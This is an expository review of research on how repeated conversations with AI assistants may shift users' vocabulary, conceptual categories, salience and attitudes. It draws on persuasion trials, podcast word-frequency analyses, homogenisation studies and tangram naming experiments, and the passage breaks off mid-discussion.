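# Measuring Shifts in Users' Conceptual Categories After Repeated AI Conversations

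## What changes when a person's concepts change

People who talk together often come to talk alike, and sometimes to think alike about what they discuss. Research on the influence of AI assistants has mostly looked for changes of opinion, such as whether someone supports a policy more or less after a conversation. Regular users may also start to use an assistant's words, sort problems as it does, or treat the same considerations as important. These changes are harder to detect because a person can undergo them and still answer every opinion question as before. Many people could be affected. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites surveys in which around a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults reported using AI every day.

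Ruth, an invented user, is a hospital nurse who tells friends she is worn out because her ward is two nurses short on most nights. Over the next six weeks, she talks with an AI assistant several evenings a week about her sleep, her dread before shifts and whether to cut her hours. By the end, she says she has "burnout", which she sees as a matter of her own resilience, and she looks for ways to recover faster and say "no" more often. She no longer mentions staffing. Her answers to a questionnaire on hospital policy are the same before and after the six weeks: 80 out of 100 for legal minimum staffing levels, 65 for a cap on overtime and 30 for mindfulness classes at work.

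Her vocabulary changed, and she now says "burnout" instead of "worn out". Her categorisation, meaning the kind of problem she takes her exhaustion to be, changed from staffing to personal resilience. The salience of staffing fell, meaning that the short-handed nights come to mind less readily and weigh less when she considers what to do. Her attitudes, meaning how she rates proposals when asked, did not change.

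A person's use of a new word is weak evidence that the rest of their thinking has changed. The World Health Organization's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019), a notice about its international classification of diseases, describes burn-out as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. The definition attributes it to chronic workplace stress that "has not been successfully managed", but doesn't specify who should have managed it. Ruth could therefore say "burnout" and mean exactly what she meant in March. Similarly, in *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) describe an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist who share the word "motion" but would misunderstand each other, because the Aristotelian uses it to explain changes of quality and the Newtonian uses it to explain the paths of projectiles.

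People can also start to categorise something differently while using the same words for it. Ruth might still say "worn out" but begin to treat it as something to fix in herself. This would matter in practice because how she categorises the problem influences which remedies she considers. *Workplace Mental Health Programs for Healthcare Workers* (Jacob, Malaiyappan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 studies and distinguished programmes that help workers withstand their conditions, such as mindfulness and resilience training, from those that change workload, staffing or scheduling. Thirty-nine of the studies evaluated programmes for individuals, seven evaluated organisational changes and three combined the two. Jacob and colleagues say the imbalance is partly because a mindfulness course is easier to test in a randomised trial than a new rota. An assistant that summarised this literature faithfully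 would talk mostly about resilience, which could steer nurses away from staffing as a remedy even if nobody intended that.

*Resilience during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of mental health staff in England's National Health Service, raises the worry that a focus on resilience can overshadow organisational causes, and that staff who are already resilient may blame themselves for struggling. Whether an assistant led Ruth to focus on resilience is a separate question from whether doing so would have wronged her.

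Salience can also fall without any other change. If a colleague asked Ruth whether understaffing exhausts people, she might answer "of course" and mean it. She no longer has the thought unprompted, but she has not reclassified anything. An attitude can change on its own too. Suppose Ruth learns that an overtime cap would cost her £200 a month and lowers her rating from 65 to 40. She still describes and sorts her exhaustion as before, and she thinks of the same things first.

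The story assumes that assistants sort problems differently from the people who bring them, and there is some evidence that they do. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, had four language models classify 11,565 posts from a relationship-advice forum on Reddit into 70 categories. All four agreed on only 17.8% of the posts. With so many categories, some of the disagreement must be between similar ones, but not all of it. One post came from a 19-year-old with severe anxiety about large groups, whose boyfriend insisted that she spend every weekend with his family. One model classified this as a boundary violation. The others chose unequal effort, a disapproving family and family conflict, none of which implies that anyone is doing her harm.

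The models also used therapeutic language at two to nearly five times the rate of the forum's top-voted comments, even on practical matters. When a woman asked about splitting rent with a better-paid partner, a forum member suggested dividing it in proportion to income, while a model advised her to honour her boundaries around financial security. Van Nuenen used inexpensive models, and the forum rewards bluntness, so the difference between a model's advice and an ordinary friend's is probably smaller. The study also measured the advice, not the people who might take it, so it only makes Ruth's story plausible.

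### How a persuasion study works

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used the usual method for measuring how an AI conversation affects someone in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study of 76,977 UK adults. Each participant was assigned one political issue, gave a baseline rating from 0 to 100 of their agreement with three statements about it, and explained their view in a text box. The treatment group then chatted with a language model instructed to persuade them. Chats could run from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the same statements again, and the researchers compared the two groups' average final ratings, adjusting for the baseline ratings.

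Random assignment makes the comparison fair. Chance alone decides who talks to the persuasive model, so in a large sample the two groups will be roughly alike in age, politics, mood and everything else, including traits nobody measured. If participants had chosen their own group, the people who like AI would have ended up in one group, and any difference might have come from their attitude toward AI.

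The control group shows how much people would have changed anyway. In a made-up example, the treated group's average rises from 50 to 62 while the control group's rises from 50 to 52, perhaps because of something in the news. The estimated effect of the conversation is then 10 points, not 12. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) makes this point about an earlier trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT and reported slightly less loneliness and less socialising over time. That trial had no control group, so those changes may have reflected trends in the wider population.

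The design works well for testing whether an assistant can win votes for a policy. Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of nearly 12 points for one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and showed that conversation shifted people's views more than a 200-word persuasive message did.

### What the rating leaves out

On the same scale, Ruth gives the item "Hospitals should have legal minimum staffing levels" an 80, as she did in March. But the item supplies the vocabulary, presents the issue as one of staffing, and brings staffing to mind when the researcher wants to know whether she would have thought of it unaided. The wording therefore fixes three of the four things that might have changed, and her rating measures only the remaining one.

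The 80 may not even mean what it meant before. In March it might have meant "this would solve my problem", and in May "a decent idea, for wards that need it". Researchers who study patients' reports of their own health call this response shift. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, define it as occurring whenever a change in the score is not fully explained by change in what the score is supposed to measure. They trace the idea to a 1976 typology of change in organisations and the term to a 1979 education paper on a training programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, though in interviews they said the programme had helped. The proposed explanation was that they had acquired a stricter idea of what counts as dogmatic.

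Vanier and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. A person may recalibrate, as when someone who rates their back pain at 5 out of 10 rates the same pain at 3 after experiencing the far worse pain of a kidney stone. A person may reprioritise, as when friendships come to matter more to someone's quality of life after a car crash has impaired their movement. Or a person may reconceptualise, as when someone who thought of exhaustion as physical counts it as part of mental health after a period of depression. Reprioritising is close to a change of salience, and reconceptualising is close to a change of categorisation. The two are not always easy to distinguish in real people. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of interview-based health studies, found that they commonly occurred together.

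Judging the size of such shifts requires a common unit, because a five-point difference is large on a scale where everyone answers within a few points of everyone else, but trivial on one where answers run from 0 to 100. The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If d is 0.5 and the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 69% of the other group.

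*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 health studies. Of these, 130 detected response shift somewhere, but only 16% of the individual effects tested showed it. Typical effect sizes were between 0.2 and 0.3 for recalibration, but rarely exceeded 0.15 for reprioritisation and reconceptualisation, the kinds that resemble Ruth's. By the standard formula, a two-group experiment needs about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15. A small study that finds no effect is therefore little reassurance. The effects of an assistant may be larger or smaller than those of illness.

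Health researchers have also developed ways to detect the shift. In the "then-test", patients at the end of a study rate their original condition again, and the researcher compares this rating with the one they gave at the time, though memory can distort the later rating. Another method has patients name the five areas of life that matter most to them and divide 100 points among them, once at the start and once at the end. If Ruth had done the same with the causes of her exhaustion, "staffing" would have been on her list in March, with a good share of the points, and gone from it in May, a change that her policy ratings missed.

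Persuasion studies often already collect similar material. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to explain their attitudes in their own words at the start and to give a reason for any change at the end. They measured persuasion with scale ratings, but researchers could also examine such answers for the words people used and the considerations they raised.

Researchers also cannot assume that the attitude scale is a good proxy for the other outcomes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which AI conversations changed both attitudes and behaviour, such as signing a petition, but the two changes were uncorrelated. The conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Behaviour is different from categorisation and salience, so the result does not apply directly to Ruth. It does show that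 one conversation can have separate effects, and that measuring one may reveal nothing about another.

### Comparing texts by meaning

Free answers have to be compared somehow, and counting shared words misses paraphrase. "I need to bounce back faster" and "my resilience is low" have no word in common. Many studies therefore use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that a language model computes for a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow, and the semantic similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

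similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose each text has only two numbers, with (4, 1) for the assistant's advice on resilience, (1, 4) for Ruth's account in March and (3, 2) for her account in May. Compared with the advice, her March account scores 8 / 17, or about 0.47, and her May account scores 14 / (√17 × √13), or about 0.94.

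A rise from 0.47 to 0.94 would show that Ruth's writing had moved towards the assistant's, but not which of her concepts had moved. Two texts on the same subject tend to score high whoever wrote them, and a sentence often scores close to its own negation. Van Nuenen found a related limit when trying to sort the forum posts automatically. Two standard programs, one based on embeddings, found only two coarse clusters in the whole collection, because people in distress use much the same words whether the trouble is infidelity or a controlling partner, and differ instead in how they tell the story. Alongside any similarity score, a full test on someone like Ruth would therefore need other people's conversations for comparison and tasks that make her sort cases.

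### During the conversation, just after it, and weeks later

The timing of the measurement matters as much as the choice of measure. Conversation partners routinely adapt to each other, and Rane and colleagues describe an influential theory in cognitive science that this adjustment is part of what makes communication succeed. If Ruth types "burnout" because the assistant just used the word, she may only be keeping the exchange smooth, and she may drop the word when the conversation ends.

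Carryover is change that still shows in a later task she does without the AI, such as an email to her manager an hour afterwards. Lasting change still shows weeks later, for example in whether she brings up staffing at a ward meeting about rotas.

The effects of a conversation can fade at different speeds. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a short conversation with a language model moved people's reported value priorities by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) relative to a control group. By the next task this shift was near zero, but the advice participants wrote in that task still contained words and ideas from their own conversations. Measuring only values at that point would have missed this remaining effect. Changes in attitudes can last longer: Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after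 a month.

A follow-up of that sort measures how the effect of one short session wears off. Ruth had six weeks of conversations, and the effects of many sessions may build on one another, or she may get used to the assistant and discount what it says. To find out, researchers have to bring the same people back repeatedly. *Talk2AI* (2026) objects that studies of persuasion often treat attitude change as a single end-point. It had participants discuss one fixed topic with one of four language models over four weeks. In *Tailored to you*, participants came to see the chatbot as more competent and felt closer to it as the sessions went on. By the sixth week, Ruth may be listening to the assistant quite differently than she did on the first evening.

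## Words from ChatGPT in podcasts and in a picture-naming game

The change in vocabulary is the best documented of the changes in Ruth's story. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether people have begun to say the words ChatGPT overuses, even when they talk without its help. Their July 2026 revision combines a large analysis of podcasts with an experiment in which people played a picture game with a chatbot.

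Yakura and colleagues studied speech because a scientist whose abstract contains "delve" may have pasted the sentence from ChatGPT without ever adopting the word. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already found that words such as "significant" and "crucial" became more common after 2022 in machine-learning researchers' conference abstracts and, to a lesser degree, in their talks. But a speaker can draft a talk with ChatGPT too, so Yakura and colleagues looked for unscripted conversations.

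### How much ChatGPT overuses a word

Yakura and colleagues took human-written texts, asked OpenAI's models to polish, improve or clarify them, and compared how many texts contained a given word before and after. For each word they computed a log-odds ratio:

log-odds ratio = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

p₁ is the share of edited texts that contain the word, p₀ is the share of originals that contain it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a word appears in 1 of 1,000 originals and in 50 of the 1,000 edited versions. Its odds rise from 1:999 to 50:950, a factor of about 53, and the logarithm of 53 is about 4. A value of 0 would mean the word was as common after editing as before, and a negative value would mean the models tended to remove it.

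The ratio depends on the model, the kind of text and the instruction, and nobody knows how often people use each combination. The researchers therefore mixed three models, three collections of scientific abstracts and three instructions in 1,000 random proportions, and took the median result as the word's GPT score. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4, ahead of "underscore", "comprehend" and "bolster". The score describes ChatGPT's word choice when it edits scientific abstracts, which may differ from its word choice in a chat about sleep.

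### Conversations that nobody scripted

The podcast collection began with about 1.4 million English-language episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. Software that tells voices apart was used to keep only episodes with at least two speakers and four exchanges in a ten-minute stretch from the middle. Some of the 931,450 remaining episodes were scripted, such as news bulletins that two hosts read aloud.

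To find episodes with spontaneous speech, three research assistants who did not know the purpose of the study rated clips from 399 episodes on a scale from "clearly scripted" to "clearly spontaneous". They listened for fillers, repetitions, corrections and hesitations, and judged a clip spontaneous if it had about five of these in 30 seconds. Yakura and colleagues trained an audio classifier on the ratings, and it was about 90% accurate on episodes not used in training. They used it to select 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk.

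They transcribed every episode with the same software, because switching programs could have looked like a change in how people speak. They also used a language model to discard uses of a word in the wrong sense. A raw count of "swift", for example, would include Taylor Swift and Apple's programming language. A host who prepared with ChatGPT an hour earlier and then talked freely would still pass the filter, and no classifier could prevent this.

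### What "delve" would have done without ChatGPT

Podcasters' vocabulary also changes for reasons unrelated to how ChatGPT writes. In the same recordings, "pandemic" and "vaccine" became rarer after 2022 and "GPU" became more common. To estimate ChatGPT's effect on "delve", the researchers needed to know how often people would have said the word if ChatGPT had never appeared. A randomised trial would measure this with a control group, but they could not observe a world without ChatGPT.

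Yakura and colleagues used the synthetic control method, which compares a case with a weighted mixture of other cases. They compared "delve" with a mixture of other words, just as economists had compared California with a mixture of other states to study its tobacco control programme.

For each month they calculated the share of episodes in which someone said a form of "delve". They then chose candidate words, called donors, for the mixture. They ruled out the 20 words closest to "delve" in meaning. If speakers switch from "explore" to "delve", "explore" becomes rarer, and using it for comparison would exaggerate the rise of "delve". They also ruled out words that ChatGPT clearly overuses or underuses. From the rest they picked the 100 words whose trends in use were most similar to that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

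A program then gave each donor a weight. The weights could not be negative, had to add up to 1, and were the ones that made the mixture match the earlier course of "delve" as closely as possible:

synthetic "delve" = 0.236 × "arc" + 0.198 × "dose" + 0.161 × "convey" + 0.121 × "trauma" + 0.107 × "Mars" + …

Each word in the formula stands for the logarithm of its frequency in a given month, and six more words share the remaining weight. The donor words need not be related in meaning to "delve". The method assumes only that a mixture that tracked "delve" for six years would have continued to track it if ChatGPT had not been released. Any gap between the actual and synthetic frequencies after the release is the estimated effect of ChatGPT. If the mixture implied that 2% of episodes would contain "delve" and 2.88% did, the word would be 44% above its expected level.

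That was the average gap in science and technology podcasts between 13 and 18 months after the release. To check whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers repeated the procedure for each of the 100 donors, as though ChatGPT had promoted that word instead. For each word, they compared the gap after the release with the gap before it. "Delve" ranked first of the 101 words, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest this test can produce.

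The rise of "delve" remained when the researchers weighted all 100 donors by how well each one matched (p = 0.04), and when they left out the ten podcasts that used the word most. The first check addresses a possible problem with some of the donors. "Dose" was probably common while vaccines were in the news, and its later decline would have lowered the synthetic line and made the rise of "delve" look bigger.

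The results differed between kinds of podcast. This table gives the use of "delve" relative to its synthetic control, with 95% confidence intervals, from the analysis by Yakura and colleagues:

| Podcasts | Months 13–18 after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22% to +63%) | −15% (−35% to +8%) |
| Education | +32% (−5% to +75%) | −11% (−40% to +31%) |
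| Business | +31% (0% to +67%) | −30% (−50% to +3%) |
| Mixed sample | +9% (−15% to +32%) | −35% (−57% to −7%) |
| Sports | −7% (−40% to +41%) | −38% (−68% to +13%) |

Only the science and technology podcasts show a clear rise. The rise is borderline in business and education, and there may have been none in sports or the mixed sample. People who talk about technology probably read ChatGPT's prose earlier and more often, which would explain the pattern, but nobody measured how much any speaker had used ChatGPT.

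The gap peaked around the middle of 2024 and then closed. All five estimates for the most recent six months are below zero, though only the interval for the mixed sample excludes zero. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" may simply have returned to its expected level. The later estimates are also less reliable than the earlier ones, because by 2026 the synthetic control was projecting more than three years beyond the data the researchers fitted it to.

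### The other overused words

Because a change in one word could be due to chance, Yakura and colleagues applied the method to 3,535 word stems in the science and technology podcasts. For each stem, they fitted a line to the gap between real and synthetic use and estimated how much its slope changed at ChatGPT's release. Among the 36 words in the top 1% of GPT scores, 28 accelerated (13 clearly) and 8 slowed (2 clearly). On average, these 36 words gained about 7% a year relative to their earlier trend, compared with about 3% for the top 10% of words and 1% for the whole vocabulary.

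They also tested 28 earlier months as false launch dates for ChatGPT. The top 1% of words showed almost no acceleration at any of these dates, so the change is specific to the period after the real launch. Leaving out "delve" made little difference.

The results for individual words were less consistent. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their expected levels after "delve" had fallen back, while "underscore", the word ChatGPT overused most after "delve", became rarer in speech. Words that ChatGPT underuses did not decline, so podcasters seem to have picked up some of its vocabulary without giving up their own.

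Something that began around ChatGPT's launch evidently made the chatbot's characteristic words more common in conversation. The podcasts cannot show how each speaker picked up the words. Someone might have learned "delve" from a chatbot, from an article that a chatbot had edited, or from a colleague who had read such an article.

### The picture-naming game

The experiment isolated the most direct route. Yakura and colleagues recruited 500 people online and analysed data from 496, after excluding four with colour vision deficiencies. They preregistered the study by publishing their plan before collecting the data, so they could not choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

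Each participant saw six cartoon pictures and asked the chatbot questions to work out which one it was looking at. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had secret instructions about which words to use, so it always said "mug" with some participants and "cup" with others. The game used 18 such pairs, including "couch" and "sofa", "to fix" and "to repair", and "shiny" and "glossy", and each participant encountered nine. After choosing a picture, participants learned whether they were right and then described the correct one aloud. They played 12 rounds, in which each of the nine words came up four times.

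The chatbot used one word from each pair of synonyms, chosen at random for each participant, so participants' existing habits cannot explain the results. During the game, participants used a word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 17% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym.

People might do this only to keep the game running smoothly. The participants therefore spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles, then described new pictures, with no chatbot present, for someone who would supposedly play later. They still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Finally, when they saw pictures of the nine items and chose the label they preferred, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence.

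When the researchers asked, only 15 of the 496 participants said they had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words. The others had picked up its vocabulary without realising it.

This is good evidence of carryover, since the words outlasted the conversation and appeared in descriptions of pictures that the chatbot had never discussed. But the game made carryover easy, because the chatbot was instructed never to repeat a participant's own synonym, whereas an ordinary assistant can adopt the user's word. The later descriptions were also still for a player of the same game, so some participants may have thought "mug" was the word that works in this game. The preference task is less open to that explanation, because nobody had to guess a picture from the answer.

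### From a new word to a new concept

Yakura and colleagues end by asking what other associations and ways of thinking might spread by the same route. Their experiment could not answer this, because they chose pairs of familiar words that name the same easily drawn thing and differ little in formality. A participant who switches from "cup" to "mug" still picks out the same object and presumably still groups it with the same things. To detect a change of category, researchers would need to ask about borderline cases, such as whether a tall beaker without a handle counts as a mug. Studies in which partners name unfamiliar shapes together come closer to this, because researchers can test shapes that the partners never discussed.

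"Worn out" and "burnout" are a different sort of pair. Because the World Health Organization ties burnout to work, a new baby can wear someone out without giving them burnout. The experiment gives a reason to expect Ruth to take up the word "burnout", but it doesn't show whether she would also take up some of the theory linking it to work.

The delay was also only three minutes of puzzles, which is enough to show that participants were doing more than echoing the last thing they had read. Yakura and colleagues call the result "entrenchment", meaning that repeated exposure made the word easier to retrieve from long-term memory. They accept that a single session captures only an early signal of it, and they did not test participants again the next day.

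The decline of "delve" is also hard to interpret. Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, points out that OpenAI's newer models began using the word less at about the same time as the public came to recognise it as a sign of AI writing. Yakura and colleagues found that editing by GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds of "delve" in preprint abstracts by about 380. GPT-4o multiplied them by 40, and GPT-5 by 0.7, which is slightly below human use. Podcasters may have said "delve" less because they encountered it less, or because they did not want to sound like a chatbot.

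The estimates for the mixed sample may reflect avoidance, since reduced exposure would explain a return to the old level better than a fall below it. The evidence is thin because the same sample never showed a clear rise. Han proposes a better test that compares words that models overuse equally but that differ in how widely people recognise them as AI-sounding. Mezeklieva's master's thesis, *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (2026), studies this kind of avoidance among writers.

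If people do avoid such words, word counts can either overstate or understate the assistant's influence. Ruth might go back to "worn out" because a colleague teased her for sounding like a chatbot when she said "burnout", yet still regard her exhaustion as a lack of resilience. A researcher who had only her word counts would conclude that the assistant's influence had ended.

### Do people's ideas become more alike, or only their prose?

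Millions of people use the same few models, so small influences on each person could together reduce variety across a population. Han distinguishes the spread of a word from convergence, which requires people to become more alike. For example, "delve" can become more common while the rest of the language stays just as varied.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, measured variety directly, using more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. The researchers scored the complexity of Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, and calculated how much the scores varied each month. The variance fell in all three after ChatGPT's release, although in the abstracts it had already been falling and then fell faster. Increases in AI-written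 text helped to predict later drops in variance on Reddit and in the abstracts, but the researchers detected no such link in the news articles.

These trends combine texts that people wrote themselves with texts that a model wrote for them. To see how a model changes a person's draft, the team had three models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Across the study's datasets and models, rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50%. Yet 87% of the rewritten texts had a semantic similarity above 0.95 with their originals. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press notice about the study, describes this as more similar writing "without changing the overall meaning".

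A similarity of 0.95 is weaker evidence than that phrase suggests, because the researchers compared each text only with its own rewrite and gave no benchmark for how similar two different stories would be. In one example, a story's narrator sits strapped to a wooden chair. The model's rephrasing included the details that the straps were leather and held the narrator's wrists. Its more concise version kept the scene but left out both details, which the author had chosen to mention.

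*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports larger changes of meaning. In its experiment, people who relied heavily on a model produced nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. Models told to correct only the grammar of essays from 2021 still altered the meaning significantly. The paper also found that AI-generated peer reviews at a large AI conference put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research. Both sets of findings can be true, because an essay that defends a proposal and one that stays neutral can still have a high semantic similarity.

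Computer code makes it easier to separate the wording from the idea. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analysed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where entrants compete to solve the same machine-learning problem. He first looked at the "seed", a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable and that programmers regard as arbitrary. Many already used 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Before ChatGPT, the share of seeded programs that contained a 42 grew by about 0.3 percentage points a month. Burtch's estimates imply that it grew by about 1.2 points a month afterwards, and by May 2026 it had reached 91.9%.

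He then compared the programs within each contest in two ways. One measure counted the literal pieces of code they shared, such as variable names. The other used embeddings from a model built for code search, which place programs close together when they take the same approach. Burtch checked both measures on test programs that combined five approaches with five naming styles. The first measure grouped the programs by naming style and the second grouped them by approach.

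After ChatGPT's release, the programs grew more alike in their literal code, but Burtch found no significant change in how similar their approaches were. His estimate for approach is imprecise, however, and the average distance between approaches could have fallen as steeply as it did for literal code. Firmer evidence for the difference comes from his estimate of how many independent directions the programs in a contest vary in, which fell for literal code but stayed level for approach. However, contests with more AI-written comments had somewhat more similar approaches, an association about half as strong as the one for literal code.

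Burtch explains the pattern by what people specify and what they delegate. An entrant tells the assistant which algorithm to use but doesn't mention the seed, the variable names or the code that loads the data. Convergence was strongest in details like these, while the calls to machine-learning algorithms did not converge. Kaggle also rewards entrants for finding something their rivals have missed. Burtch expects approaches to converge more where people care only that a problem gets solved, or where they assume the model knows better.

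Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that language models narrow thought as well as expression in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a review with the same first author as the study of 880,000 texts. They argue that models favour common phrasings, viewpoints and styles of reasoning because they learn to produce likely continuations. Because so many people consult the same models, they receive similar suggestions about what to consider, and may come to treat the model's way of framing a problem as the normal one. In an account by USC Dornsife, the college where Dehghani works, Sourati says the result is "standardized expressions and thoughts across users".

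The review cites several experiments in support. People who wrote with a model that leaned towards one side of an issue moved towards that side in a later survey. Indian participants who used AI suggestions to write about subjects such as food produced essays closer to those of Americans, with fewer references to local rituals and symbols. People who brainstormed with ChatGPT each had more ideas, but the ideas varied less from person to person.

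The survey result shows an effect on people themselves, but on their attitudes rather than their concepts. The essays and the brainstorming show what people produce while the model is helping, and someone may accept a suggestion about food without thinking of food any differently the next day. Han argues that converging language cannot by itself demonstrate converging thought, and that researchers need separate measures of how people organise concepts, judge, remember or reason.

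Even so, Burtch's distinction helps explain why the two sides find different things. In the rewriting study, the models changed the style of content that people had already supplied, whereas people in the brainstorming experiments asked the model for the content itself, and that content converged. Ruth is closer to the brainstormers. She tells the assistant she is tired and asks what to do about it, without saying what kind of problem it is. Because she leaves the assistant to categorise the problem, the continuing variety of approaches on Kaggle is little reassurance about her.

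The review also gives an example of the kind of measure Han asks for. When researchers asked children to group animals, Menominee children in the United States often grouped those that share a habitat or depend on one another, while European-American children tended to group them by biological type. Researchers could give people a task like this before and after months of using an assistant, and look for changes that word counts would not reveal. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani say the field still lacks long-term studies of how reliance on these models affects abstraction and reasoning.

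## Partners who name shapes together and the shapes they never discussed

Two people talking about an unfamiliar object usually start with long descriptions and end with a short name. Psychologists often study this with tangrams, which are built from simple geometric pieces and can look like several things at once. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a player who begins with "a dog smiling and looking left with its tail pointed up". After a few rounds, both players just say "happy dog".

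"Cup" and "mug" pick out the same object in much the same way, but "happy dog" favours one reading of the figure. A player who first saw a teapot has to start treating the spout as a tail. In a paper that Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016) call a classic, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark (1996) argued that partners who agree on a name also temporarily agree on how to conceptualise the object, which they called a conceptual pact. If Ruth had formed one with her assistant, she would have adopted both the word "burnout" and a way of seeing her exhaustion.

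Pacts seem to be tied to the partner and the task. Ji and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which speakers kept using a name even when a less specific one would have been enough. The speakers did not necessarily use that name with a new partner, and they dropped it when the task changed. A pact with an assistant might therefore end when the chat does.

A shared name is also poor evidence that a pact exists. Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, distinguish two reasons partners might converge on an expression. They may have agreed to view the object in a particular way, or they may be following a precedent, reusing "happy dog" because it worked last time. The player who sees a teapot could therefore keep using the name without ever seeing a dog.

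Lexical alignment is the reuse of a partner's words. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists several explanations for it. Hearing a word may automatically make it easier to produce, speakers may deliberately adapt to their partner, or reusing a familiar expression may save effort. Any of these could happen without changing how the speaker sees the object. Conceptual alignment is a larger change, in which partners grow more similar in how they group and describe things, including things they never discussed.

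A person and an AI system can use the same words for different concepts, as the two physicists did with "motion". In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) imagine a client who asks a system to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The client means bold shapes and little text, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons.

### Shapes that never came up

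Suppose a researcher tells Ruth about an exhausted teacher with 36 pupils in every class. In March, Ruth would have asked about the class sizes. If in May she asks how the teacher could build up her resilience, she is applying the idea of resilience to a new case rather than just repeating a phrase, because she and the assistant never discussed teachers. The teacher is a transfer item, a test case from outside the conversation.

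Ji and colleagues used transfer items, which are shapes the partners never discussed, to decide between two accounts of what happens when partners name something together. On the first account, the new name works like a person's name, and knowing that one neighbour is called Max doesn't help you name the man across the road. On the second, naming things together brings the partners' concepts closer, so they should also describe other shapes more similarly, especially shapes that resemble the ones they discussed.

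The researchers recruited 163 pairs online and analysed 151, excluding those that did not finish or left many answers blank. They took their shapes from a collection of more than 1,000 tangrams and grouped them into "threads" of three similar shapes, such as three that each resemble a person walking. Each pair worked with ten threads. One shape from each thread was used in a naming game, and the other two served as transfer items.

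Participants first worked alone and typed a description of each of the 20 transfer items. They then played the game with a partner, using the other ten shapes. One player described a highlighted shape and the other tried to pick it out. They could chat as much as they needed before both learned whether the choice was right. Five of the ten shapes appeared in all five blocks of the game, and the other five, the control items, appeared only once. Finally, the partners took turns describing the 20 transfer items to each other, with one message per shape and no feedback. Each partner described one of the two transfer items in every thread.

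Ji and colleagues then compared one partner's description of a shape with the other partner's description of its lookalike, before and after the game. They used embeddings to score how close the descriptions were in meaning. As a check, they asked 31 other people which of two pairs of descriptions was more similar, and the embedding scores agreed with the majority 83.6% of the time.

### A score for one transfer item

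An invented pair, Ana and Ben, shows how a before-and-after score works. It is easier to follow with a count of shared words, the Jaccard index, which Ji and colleagues also used:

similarity = number of words in both descriptions / number of different words in the two together

Before the game, Ana calls one shape a "bird with folded wings" and Ben calls its lookalike a "bowing person". If we leave out "with" and ignore word endings, they use five different words and share none, so the score is 0 / 5 = 0. During the game they settle on "monk" for the third shape in the thread. Afterwards Ana writes "monk with folded arms" and Ben writes "bowing monk". They now share one word out of four, so the score is 1 / 4 = 0.25. An embedding would also have captured some similarity if Ben had written "priest".

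Ana and Ben's conversation may account for only a small part of the 0.25 rise in their score. Cleo, who played with someone else, also described Ben's shape. She called it a "kneeling person" before her game and a "person with crossed arms" after it. Her score with Ana rose from 0 to 1 / 5 = 0.20, although the two have never communicated. Most of Ana's convergence with Ben would then come from something everyone learned from the game, perhaps that it helps to mention arms, and only 0.05 would depend on their having played together.

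Researchers can make this comparison with real data by computing the same score for mismatched pairs, meaning people who took part in the same study but never met.

### What Ji and colleagues found

As expected, partners chose the repeated shapes more accurately as the naming game went on, and their descriptions became shorter and more like each other's.

The partners' descriptions of shapes they had never discussed became more similar on average (b = 0.03, 95% credible interval 0.02 to 0.03). This increase is small on a scale with a maximum of 1, but how small depends on how much scores vary between ordinary pairs of descriptions.

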